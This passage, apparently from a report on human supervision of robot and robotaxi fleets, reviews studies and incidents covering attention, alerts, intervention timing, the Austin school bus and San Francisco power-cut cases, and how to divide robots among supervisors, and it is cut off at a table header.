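Some robots attract more attention than others even without alerts. Zhou and colleagues built a tool, also called Attune, to find out which ones attract a particular supervisor's attention. It tracks her eyes while she watches two robots, then replays some of the moments when her gaze moved so she can explain why. A language model groups her explanations into patterns, which she can correct. Designers could eventually use the resulting *attention profile* to adjust how robots behave, for instance so that an idle robot doesn't distract her from one doing something risky.

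Twelve people with no experience of the task each watched eight minutes of recorded video of robots in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. The researchers scored each type of robot behaviour by dividing its share of the gaze shifts between the two robots by its share of the time. A behaviour that filled 20 per cent of the time and drew 30 per cent of the shifts would score 1.5. Fine movements of the arm and gripper scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1.

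Failures can be hard to catch on video because a stuck robot looks much like an idle one. One participant reported feeling bored when a robot got stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover a new object.

The case for individual profiles is weaker. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), agreement between participants' rankings of which actions drew their gaze was 0.24 overall, but 0.54 to 0.70 among people who watched the same kind of scene. The scene may therefore matter more than the person, in which case one good layout would work for most supervisors. This is uncertain because everyone saw a different pair of recordings and had to talk aloud to the robots, which may have affected where they looked. Some participants also doubted their own explanations, including one who could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or had made them "fake remember".

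Zhou and colleagues have not yet tested whether a profile helps anyone notice a failure, or how it would work alongside alerts. They warn that employers could use the recordings for surveillance and recommend deleting the data after the calibration session.

### Alerts by touch

A supervisor watching one robot's video may overlook an icon elsewhere on screen, but she would still feel a vibration. Wickens has long argued that tasks interfere less with each other when they use different senses. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, using a vest with 40 small vibrating motors.

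Eighteen people monitored one simulated car or drone at a time while up to three other vehicles converged on it. A vest vibrated to indicate the direction of an approaching vehicle. Participants used the screens alone, the vest alone with the screens switched off, or both. In the drone scenario, situation awareness scores averaged 16.0 with the screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether the screens were on or off. Workload ratings did not differ significantly, but the study had little power to detect a difference.

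The scores add participants' own ratings of how well they understood what was happening and how much attention they had available, then subtract their ratings of how demanding the situation was. In the drone scenario, about three-fifths of the gain from the vest alone came from lower ratings of demand, which is unsurprising because the screens were off. Participants rated their understanding significantly higher than with screens alone only when they had both the vest and the screens. They also reported the number, positions and order of the approaching vehicles, but Wang and colleagues do not give the accuracy of those reports, so it is unclear whether the vest helped people detect hazards or only made them feel better informed.

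The vest was also tested under easier conditions than a fleet would present. It gave no false alarms, and every vibration referred to the same vehicle. Sweeping vibrations confused people in pilot tests when several hazards appeared together, so the researchers used simple taps instead. With twelve robots, the taps would also have to indicate which robot was in trouble.

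## From noticing a problem to correcting it

An alert signals only that a robot may be in trouble. The supervisor still has to find out what is wrong and correct it, usually while doing something else.

### The steps of an intervention

Suppose robot 9 has taken the wrong branch of a path and is heading for a busy road. A full intervention has eight steps:

1. Notice: the supervisor sees or hears the alert.
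2. Switch: she leaves robot 4 and opens robot 9's camera.
3. Rebuild situation awareness: she works out where the robot is, which way it is facing and what is near it.
4. Diagnose: she works out why it is going the wrong way.
5. Choose: she decides whether to stop it, reroute it or leave it alone.
6. Act: she enters the command.
7. Confirm: she checks that the robot has done what she intended.
8. Return: she goes back to the other robots and catches up on what she missed.

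Researchers have timed some of these steps, but in different tasks, so the times can't be added together. In Porat and colleagues' study, soldiers noticed most marked faults in about 5 seconds but often needed minutes to find the source. In Manzey and colleagues' study, students took about 28 seconds to order a repair even when the computer supplied the diagnosis. Noticing a problem may therefore take only a small part of the total time needed to correct it.

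Robot 9 moves at 1.3 metres per second and is 21 metres from the kerb, so it will enter the road in about 16 seconds. The times below are invented and compare sending the robot a new route with stopping it first.

| Step | New route | Stop first |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Switch | 1 second | 1 second |
| Rebuild situation awareness | 6 seconds | 2 seconds, enough to see the road ahead |
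| Diagnose | 4 seconds | Later |
| Choose | 2 seconds | Later |
| Act | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Command arrives and robot responds | 1 second | 1 second |
| Total | 21 seconds | 10 seconds |

The new route takes effect 5 seconds too late, when the robot is 6.5 metres into the road. The stop command takes effect with 6 seconds to spare. Stopping first takes more of her time overall, because she still has to diagnose the problem and enter a route, but she can do that while the robot waits on the pavement.

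She can easily lose those 6 seconds. If she spends 10 seconds finishing with robot 4 before responding, even the stop command will come too late. Her response time also varies. If the stop takes her 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, and her times follow a normal curve, she will be too late about once in 15 attempts. A designer should therefore compare the time before harm with her slower responses rather than her average.

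The table leaves out the last two steps because they come after the robot changes course. If confirming takes 4 seconds and returning takes 5, rerouting the robot keeps the operator from attending to the others for about 30 seconds.

### Why people recover slowly

A supervisor who had been steering robot 9 herself would already know where it was and what its task was. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what people lose when automation does the work instead.

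Participants made navigation decisions for car journeys, either unaided or with a computer adviser. Depending on the condition, the adviser recommended an option, acted if the participant agreed, acted unless the participant objected, or did everything itself. The adviser then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longer than those who had worked unaided. They also understood the situation less well, although they were about as good at perceiving the individual facts. People who had kept more control lost less of their understanding.

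Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including reduced checking and poorer feedback from an automated system, but concluded that the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing. Someone who watches a computer make a decision can see the same facts as someone making it themselves, without having to work out how those facts fit together.

This was one laboratory task, so it doesn't show how many seconds a supervisor of robots would lose. But it suggests that more data on the screen may not help her much if she doesn't understand how the data fit together. A short replay of what robot 9 was doing before the alert might help more, and would be easy to test against a live picture alone.

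Robotaxi agents start with even less context. According to Waymo's reply to Senator Markey, exchanges typically last only seconds, and the agent then returns to a general pool and may next get a request from any other car. The agent has not been following that car, so all the context has to come from the question and the pictures sent with it.

The questions may also become harder as the software improves. Motional told the senator that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. If the cars no longer need help with a parked lorry, a larger share of requests will concern less familiar problems, which is broadly consistent with Bainbridge's argument.

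### Advice, remote driving and stop commands

The time an intervention takes also depends on what the person is allowed to do.

| Type of intervention | What the person must do | How delay affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Answer a question, approve a plan or suggest a path | The advice may be out of date when the vehicle uses it |
| Remote driving | Steer, brake or accelerate continuously | Every correction arrives late, and the error grows with speed |
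| Stop command | Recognise danger and give one command | The vehicle travels further before it stops |

Remote driving is the most demanding form of intervention for the operator. She has to judge speed and distance from camera images that show where the vehicle was a moment ago. If the images and her command take a combined 300 milliseconds to travel, a car at 30 mph moves 4 metres during that delay, and a car at 10 mph moves 1.3 metres. The car covers additional distance while she reacts.

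In its reply, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position after other interventions have failed. Operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says direct input begins only when the car is stationary. The low speed limit reduces the effect of delay, but the operator still has to notice a child or a kerb that the cameras show poorly.

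Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Most of the delay in remote assistance comes from the person. Waymo gives a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, but says the whole exchange, including the agent's time to review the request and reply, takes "a matter of seconds". The extra 100 milliseconds each way for centres abroad therefore matters little.

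*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, focuses more on network delay. It reports average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility. It also cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. A limit on network delay alone would leave most of the problem unsolved, because an agent who takes 8 seconds to answer is responding to an outdated view of the scene, however fast the connection is.

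The companies' main defence is that the car keeps driving itself and checks any advice before using it. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. This check protects against advice that conflicts with something the car can detect, but it is less effective when the car has requested help with something it can't resolve itself.

### The school bus in Austin

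An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how such a question can go wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is still examining the incident. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts.

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which meant that Texas law required other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

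In daylight and clear weather, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

The NTSB has not determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. The question may have contributed, because it combines two questions. An agent might answer "No" because it thought the vehicle was not a school bus, or because it thought the bus's signals were off. "Signals" could also mean indicators. Asking separately whether the red lights were flashing and whether a stop arm was out would remove that ambiguity and show investigators which part the agent got wrong.

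The agent may also have had a poor image of the bus. A flashing lamp is dark part of the time, so it can look switched off in a still picture. The three cars that passed between the bus and the Waymo car could also have blocked the view. The preliminary report doesn't describe what the agent saw or how long the agent took to answer.

Time pressure may also have contributed. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, which could discourage a second look. But it also says it immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining, which should encourage care. Expectation could also have played a part, since an agent who saw other cars driving past might have concluded that the signals were off.

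Senator Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. An ordinary network delay probably doesn't explain the mistake, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. A picture taken before the arms came out could have misled the agent, but the fault would then be in which picture the system displayed. The office also asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, though its broader concern about licences is with Waymo's overseas staff, and this agent was in Michigan.

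The office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that a car can do something illegal after receiving a wrong answer, but it doesn't establish that the answer caused the car to move. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies, and the preliminary report doesn't state what this car would have done without a reply.

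Waymo had already tried to stop its cars passing school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, says that after a software update released in August 2025, a car that had stopped for a bus could move off again because the software calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the January incident. That fix would not prevent a car from acting on a wrong answer from a person.

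The incidents continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added a 25 March case to its investigation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 9 November 2026. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, and NHTSA is trying to establish their causes. Until it does, the January case can't show how often human answers were involved.

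### Interventions that make matters worse

A supervisor can also do harm by intervening when the robot would have managed alone. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka et al., 2026) examines whether experience helps people judge when to intervene.

Twenty-seven people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics or artificial intelligence, and five were experienced. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a waypoint, a place to go next. The session then ended, and the researchers ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

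Novices intervened earliest. More experienced people waited until closer to the point when the researchers judged that the robot needed help, usually after it had been stuck for 10 seconds. Experienced participants also tended to direct the robot away from the obstacle, while novices and the intermediate group sometimes sent it on detours or, in one tunnel, into the narrow passage that caused the trouble.

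The robot explored more after help from the experienced or intermediate group than after help from novices or when left alone. Novices' help didn't significantly improve on leaving the robot alone, and some of their interventions reduced the area it explored. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8 and well above the intermediate group's 4.2. Eight participants gave no usable rating. An employer therefore can't rely on supervisors' confidence to decide who may work alone.

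In one of the tunnels, the robot did better by itself than with human help. It moved without serious trouble until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this mistake. The need to intervene is obvious when a robot has stopped, but not when it is moving steadily in the wrong direction.

The study's statistical tests appear to treat its 108 sessions as if they came from 108 people instead of 27, which makes differences between the groups seem more certain than they are. The test result for explored area also does not follow from the figures printed beside it. Only five participants were experienced, so the study is more useful for suggesting ideas than for estimating how much experience helps.

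Waiting also did little harm in the tunnels, where a stuck robot lost only exploring time. At a kerb, the same delay could let a robot roll into traffic. Training should therefore teach supervisors how long each kind of problem can safely wait, since a general rule to act early or late will be wrong for some problems.

Most participants preferred that the robot ask for help. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving novices clearer prompts and interrupting experts less. That might prevent some needless interventions.

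### Who may stop a robot

The stop command in the timeline works only if the supervisor is allowed to use it without asking anyone. If she needs a manager's approval and the manager takes 10 seconds to reply, the command takes effect after 20 seconds, when robot 9 is already in the road.

Some robotaxi staff can't step in on their own initiative. Tesla says its operators connect to a car only when internal software assigns them to it. Waymo's agents also wait for requests, and May Mobility's have no direct access to braking. These restrictions prevent unnecessary interference and make misuse harder, but they leave no role for a person who notices a problem the car has missed. Motional allows its agents, in limited circumstances, to direct a car to stop safely while they assess an unusual road condition or emergency.

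Giving everyone a stop button also creates risks, because a sudden stop on a fast road can be dangerous. Disciplining staff for needless stops will reduce them, but will probably reduce necessary stops too. For a delivery robot on a wide pavement, where a needless stop causes a minute's delay, it makes sense to let the supervisor stop the robot first and explain later.

A fault that affects every vehicle raises the same question for the whole fleet. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend operations while school buses were running. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Waymo's chief safety officer said he was confident that its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers do.

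The safety engineer Phil Koopman disputes this in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying the law around school buses. He also points out that Waymo had alternatives to a full suspension, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to avoid the buses. Settling the dispute would require the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymo and human drivers.

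Koopman asks whether people outside the company should help decide when to take a fleet off the road. There is a good case for agreeing on a threshold before an incident, because afterwards the company has to weigh its own lost revenue against other people's safety. A remote agent who answers questions from one car at a time can't decide to stop the fleet and may not know that other cars have made the same mistake.

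### Stopping safely without an answer

Some emergencies end before a human supervisor can help. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The car stopped almost immediately. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

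At 17 mph, a car covers about 15 metres in two seconds, so a remote supervisor would have had almost no chance of preventing the collision. The automation has to brake in an emergency, and people can help afterwards.

For slower problems, designers can have the vehicle reach a *minimal risk condition*, a state in which it can wait for help, such as being parked at the roadside. Aurora says its trucks must remain safe if nobody answers, and Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox describe similar arrangements for a lost connection. If a Motional agent can't solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone.

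Senator Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can reach a safe place without guidance. The objection is fair because a stationary car can itself be a hazard. Waymo's 2 mph tool and Tesla's remote driving both exist to move cars that have stopped in bad places.

One remedy is to have the robot request help before it enters a place where it can't safely stop. If robot 9 waits at the kerb until it has a clear route to the other side, the supervisor can take two minutes to diagnose the problem instead of having only 16 seconds to rescue it, and the only consequence is a late meal. This wouldn't help if the robot failed to recognise the kerb, so she would still need a stop command.

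The Austin car had already stopped when it sent its question, so waiting longer for an answer would not have endangered a child. Instead, it received a wrong answer and moved off. For questions like this, the software could keep the car stationary, whatever the agent said, until the bus drove away or the car's cameras showed that the lights were off and the arms had folded in. But cars would then sometimes block the road for no reason, perhaps in front of an ambulance. Waymo's earlier software fault came from a feature meant to prevent that kind of obstruction, so designers have to decide which obstructions justify moving.

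## Dividing robots among several supervisors

A robot that stops safely and signals for help may wait a long time if the person who should answer is busy. Most fleets need more than one supervisor, so the employer has to decide who answers which robot. This decision affects how long robots wait and determines whether anyone is responsible for noticing a *silent failure*, one that triggers no alert.

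Suppose the delivery company has grown to 96 robots and has two supervisors, Ana and Ben. It could divide the work in four basic ways.

| Arrangement | Who answers a request | Who should notice a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assignment | Ana for robots 1 to 48, Ben for robots 49 to 96 | The supervisor responsible for that robot, even while busy with another |
| Shared pool | Whoever is free | Both, so each may leave it to the other |
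| Specialisation | Ana guides stuck robots, Ben deals with customers | Whoever has watching as a task, or nobody if the employer forgot to assign it |
| Escalation | Ana, who passes hard cases to Ben | Ana, if her job includes watching; Ben sees only what she passes on |

Waymo combines a shared pool of agents with escalation to its Event Response Team. Aircraft dispatchers monitor a flight for its whole journey, but Waymo's agents do not monitor a car this way, and Waymo rejects a comparison between the two roles. If a car fails without asking for help, other software has to detect the problem, or a passenger or passer-by has to report it.

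### One queue or two

Suppose each group of 48 robots sends 24 requests an hour and each request takes two minutes on average. Ana and Ben are then busy 80 per cent of the time. If each answers only her or his own robots, the average wait before a supervisor starts on a request is

wait = average time per request × utilisation / (1 − utilisation),

or 2 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 8 minutes. If all 96 robots join one queue and whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait is

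wait = average time per request × utilisation² / (1 − utilisation²),

or 2 × 0.64 / 0.36, about 3.6 minutes.

With separate queues, about a quarter of the time one supervisor is idle while a robot waits for the other. A shared queue removes this waste without anyone working faster. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, cite a general proof that a shared queue has a shorter average wait than separate queues when requests arrive at the same rate and take equally long to handle.

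Both formulas assume that requests arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate. The time each request takes is assumed to follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. The formulas also assume that Ana and Ben are equally fast and answer requests in order of arrival, and that no robot recovers while it waits. They don't account for the limit that a waiting robot can't send another request, so real waits would be somewhat shorter in both cases.

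The most doubtful assumption is that Ana handles Ben's robots as quickly as her own. With fixed assignment, she may know that robot 12's camera fogs up on cold mornings. In a pool, she deals with robot 12 half as often and may have to work this out again. If unfamiliarity adds 13 seconds to each request, the average wait in the shared queue rises to 8 minutes, which cancels the advantage of pooling. With half as many requests, the delay would have to be about 50 seconds per request to cancel it. So familiarity matters most when supervisors are busiest, which is also when pooling looks most attractive.

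Pooling can also make it unclear who is responsible for robots that haven't raised an alert. If robot 60 is blocking a cycle lane but hasn't raised one, it isn't in any queue. An employer could pool the requests but still make Ana responsible for watching robots 1 to 48 and Ben for the rest. This would keep the shorter waits, although at 80 per cent utilisation Ana has only 12 free minutes an hour, or 15 seconds per robot.

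### Pairs who share robots

Michael Lewis, Katia Sycara and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University studied two ways to organise the control of many robots, fixed sectors and shared pools. Lewis, Wang and Chien compared them in a 2011 experiment that simulated a search for disaster victims. According to Gao and colleagues, performance did not differ significantly, and teams that shared all the robots had a slightly lower workload.

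Gao and colleagues used the Pittsburgh group's simulation for a similar experiment with 24 pairs of people, each pair supervising 24 robots. The robots chose their own routes while participants watched the camera feeds for victims and marked each one on a map. Participants could also steer a robot to get a better view. In half the pairs, each person supervised 12 robots and saw only their video. In the other half, both people saw all 24 feeds and could take control of any robot their partner wasn't steering. The system did not alert participants to victims, so the task resembles watching for silent failures.

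Sharing did not significantly change the number of victims found or missed, or the number of errors. But pairs who shared talked for about three minutes in each 25-minute session, while the other pairs talked for less than one. Among the pairs who shared, those who talked more made fewer errors. Sharing also lowered the busier partner's workload without raising the other's, and partners who shared differed more from each other in how many victims they found. Gao and colleagues conclude that stronger partners took on some of the weaker partners' work, which they call *backup behaviour*.

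Some people who shared robots may also have left the work to their partners. People who shared reported less effort and spent less time steering, and a large gap between partners could be a sign of this. The evidence for lower workload is also weaker than it looks, because the statistical test appears to treat three ratings from each person as if they came from three people.

A clearer benefit of sharing is that half the robots don't go unattended when one person becomes absorbed in a single robot. In some sessions, a beep prompted operators to move on after 30 seconds with one robot. Among pairs with fixed robots, this cut the average time between a victim appearing and being marked from 103 seconds to 88. When the software forced the switch five seconds later, the time rose to 129 seconds, perhaps because people lost track of what they were doing. Neither version made a significant difference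 for pairs who shared robots, possibly because a partner could step in.

Gao and colleagues then built a queueing simulation that reproduced the main results and used it to test other conditions. When one partner worked up to six times more slowly, that person's busy time rose to about three times the other's if each had fixed robots, but only about 1.5 times if they shared them. When one partner sometimes ignored requests for five seconds at a time, fixed assignment balanced the work better if requests came evenly from both groups of robots, and sharing balanced it better if most came from one group. Sharing is therefore more useful to an employer when the busy areas change unpredictably than when requests are already evenly spread.

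### Specialising by task

A second supervisor can help only if there is useful work for them to do. *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, 2010) compared 16 people who worked alone with 16 pairs. Everyone had six simulated robots for finding bombs inside buildings. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs also had eight robots for clearing mines outdoors.

| Average found in 20 minutes | One person | Pair |
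|---|---|---|
| Bombs, with bomb robots only | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Mines, with both kinds of robot | 28 | 30.5 |

Six robots were already enough for the five buildings, so using more at once didn't speed up the search much. Whetten and colleagues call this *task saturation*. With the mines, they saw *task diffusion*, in which the remaining work becomes harder and less important. Most mines lay around the buildings' entrances, where people knew to look and had to clear a way in. The rest were scattered and mattered less. Similarly, a second supervisor adds little if six delivery robots are all waiting for the same broken lift.

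The pairs did have more attention to spare. When there were mines to clear, each member answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone, and felt less time pressure. In another simulation, by Whetten and colleagues, two people with five robots each outperformed one person with ten, even after a 20 per cent penalty for communication, because they had time to help robots before performance fell to the minimum acceptable level. This result depends on the assumption that extra attention keeps improving a robot's performance up to a limit, and the simulation left out errors and the disruption of switching between robots.

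Nobody assigned roles, but in many pairs one person concentrated on mines and the other on bombs. The more unevenly partners divided the mine robots, the more mines they found, with a correlation of 0.89. There was no such correlation for bombs. The mine result is weaker evidence for specialising than its size suggests, because it comes from only eight pairs and the measure is partly circular. The researchers measured specialisation as the difference in how many mine robots the partners controlled, so a pair that hardly used those robots would score low on specialisation and also find few mines.

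Porat and colleagues tested a division of labour more directly in their border-fence study. When one soldier drove the robot and another watched its cameras, they missed 3 per cent of obstacles, compared with 6 per cent for people who did both jobs. They also missed 2 per cent of hazards on the fence instead of 5, and took 3 seconds to identify one instead of 9. Six people took part in the two-person version and only three in the one-person version, so the exact figures are unreliable.

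Dividing the job between a watcher and a driver added a delay. The watcher had to tell the driver to stop, so the robot often stopped late. An employer who separates watching from driving should therefore give the watcher a stop button.

### Quick questions and long rescues

A shared queue can be worse than separate ones when some requests take much longer than others. Suppose that each hour the company receives 96 questions, which take 30 seconds each on average, and just under five rescue requests, which take ten minutes each on average. Each type of request would keep one supervisor busy 80 per cent of the time.

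| Average wait | Quick questions | Rescues | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana answers questions, Ben does rescues | 2 minutes | 40 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Shared queue in order of arrival | 8.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |

Ana and Ben rescue stranded robots much sooner when they share a queue, but quick questions sometimes pile up while both are busy with rescues. The employer has to decide which robots can safely wait. Separate queues are better if a stranded robot is parked on a wide pavement and a robot with a quick question is blocking a junction.

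Escalation also keeps long cases from holding up short ones, but Ana has to recognise which cases are hard. She spends time on a case before passing it on, and Ben then has to work out the situation from scratch. A hard case that looks easy may never reach him. An agent who wrongly answers "No" to a question about a school bus, as happened in Austin, may see no reason to consult anyone else.

The second line also has limited capacity. Only Waymo's US-based response team can move a stopped car. Axios reports that about half of the roughly 70 agents on duty are in the Philippines, so at most about 35 can move a car, and probably fewer, because the response team is only part of the US staff.

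### When a team does better than one person

Porat and colleagues compared teams of drone operators with operators working alone. Both watched a building, reported vehicles entering and leaving, and tracked suspicious ones. In the three-drone test, only the operator working alone had extra software tools.

| Result | Two drones, one person | Two drones, team of two | Three drones, one person with tools | Three drones, team of three |
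|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles leaving | 2 per cent | 2 per cent | 3 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Missed vehicles entering | 4 per cent | 3 per cent | 3 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Vehicles reported more than once | 5 per cent | 15 per cent | 8 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Time for the work to settle down | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 13 minutes |

Adding a second person to the two-drone task made little difference to the number of missed vehicles but tripled the number of duplicate reports. The pairs found the work calm, even boring. With tools, one person settled into the same task in two minutes. With three drones, the team missed fewer vehicles, but a quarter of its reports were duplicates. Teams of four talked constantly and reported many vehicles several times.

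Two supervisors who both respond to robot 60 could send it contradictory commands, which is a more serious problem than duplicate reports of a passing car. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the screen showed when a partner was steering a robot. Some pairs also divided the robots informally or called out which one they were taking. A shared pool needs a similar way to show which requests are being handled, such as a mark on each one that a supervisor has opened.

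Porat and colleagues conclude from these studies that one person does better when the video feeds overlap, and a team does better when the feeds show unrelated places. This is plausible, since people watching the same street have to agree on who reports what. But the experiments did not compare overlapping and separate feeds while holding everything else constant, and the three-drone team missed fewer vehicles even though everyone was watching the same building. The tests were also small, with only six people in the two-drone test and eight in the three-drone test.

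Under their more flexible practical proposal, each person would normally control two drones and could take a third when needed. For delivery robots, Ana and Ben could likewise keep their own robots but take each other's requests once a robot has waited more than, say, two minutes. They would usually deal with robots they knew, and neither would sit idle while the other had a long queue.

### When many robots ask at once

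All these arrangements can fail if many robots need help at the same time. Suppose a network fault stops 24 of the 96 delivery robots at once, while Ana and Ben are both free. At two minutes per request, the two supervisors need 24 minutes to help all the robots, and the last robots wait 22 minutes for help to start. If other requests keep arriving at the usual rate, each supervisor has only 12 spare minutes an hour, so clearing the backlog takes about two hours.

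The 24 extra requests barely change the daily average, raising utilisation over an eight-hour shift from 80 to 85 per cent. Pooling doesn't help much, because it works by sending requests to whichever supervisor is idle, and a fault that affects both groups of robots leaves no supervisor idle.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Waymo reports that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and that, in some cases, delayed responses added to congestion.

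The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped well at first, but requests increasingly overloaded the system as the power cut continued into the evening. Waymo later disclosed figures to the state regulator, which the city's transport agency repeats in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area and stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking stops for cars.)

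The stops averaged about 145 an hour over 11 hours. If they had been evenly spaced and taken two minutes each to answer, they would have occupied only about five of Waymo's 70 or so agents. But if 420 cars had requested help at once, all 70 agents would have needed 12 minutes to answer them, leaving nobody free to help cars in other cities.

There may have been more or fewer requests than stops, since some cars may have received an answer within two minutes and others may have stopped for different reasons. Waymo (2026) adds that it can't always tell whether a stopped car could have moved without the help it received.

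The stopped cars also blocked one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Answering requests in order of arrival could therefore waste time on cars that are still blocked.

The surge also overwhelmed Waymo's emergency phone line, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. SFMTA reports that 911 dispatchers called the line 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A second support channel offers little protection if the same event overloads both channels.

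Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 p.m., but the city received the most reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 p.m. Suspending service doesn't clear the streets, because the cars still have to park or return to a depot. Most of the stopped cars eventually drove on. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two, but the city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars.

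Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The confirmation requests were also a design choice, which Waymo says it made as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars that could send them at once.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a widespread power cut, so that cars don't need to send queries about dark traffic lights. Preventing a queue of queries is probably more effective than hiring people to work through one. But the change also removes a human check that Waymo once thought worthwhile, and it won't help if the next surge has a different cause. Waymo says it can also bring in more agents when demand rises, but at a city hearing in March 2026 it couldn't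 say how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

### Changing shifts

When Ana goes home, she takes her knowledge of her robots with her. None of these team experiments tested a change of shift, so the evidence is indirect. Porat and colleagues' teams needed 10 to 13 minutes to settle into their work, which is a reason not to replace everyone at once. They also warn that people can become disoriented when they take over a drone or a target from a colleague. To help with such switches, they developed a display that shows which drone has the best view of a target. This helps the new operator see where to look, but doesn't show what the previous operator was planning to do.

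With fixed assignment, Ana's replacement takes over 48 unfamiliar robots, but Ana can explain their situation in one conversation. In a pool, the employer can replace supervisors one at a time, so somebody always knows what is happening. However, several supervisors may have dealt with the same robot, so they need a written record. If Ben has told robot 70 to wait until a street market closes, the next person to open a request from that robot needs to know.

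Bainbridge described plant operators who came in early to catch up on the state of the plant. A 15-minute overlap between eight-hour shifts would give robot supervisors time to do the same, and would add about 3 per cent to paid hours. An employer could test the overlap by comparing how many failures supervisors miss in the first half-hour of shifts with and without it.

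## Working alone and working in pairs

Two people watch the robots during a 15-minute handover, but for the rest of a quiet night there may be only one. The employer has to decide whether a second person, who could catch what the first misses, is worth the wages. Experiments have found this benefit only under some conditions.

### Three kinds of isolation

A supervisor can be isolated in three ways. She may have no colleague with her, no direct contact with the streets her robots are in, or nobody who ever reviews how she does the job. Fixing one of these doesn't fix the others. If Ana and Ben sit at neighbouring desks, they have company, but both still see the robots only through cameras, and perhaps nobody checks their work.

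| What is missing | Alertness | Correcting errors | Willingness to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
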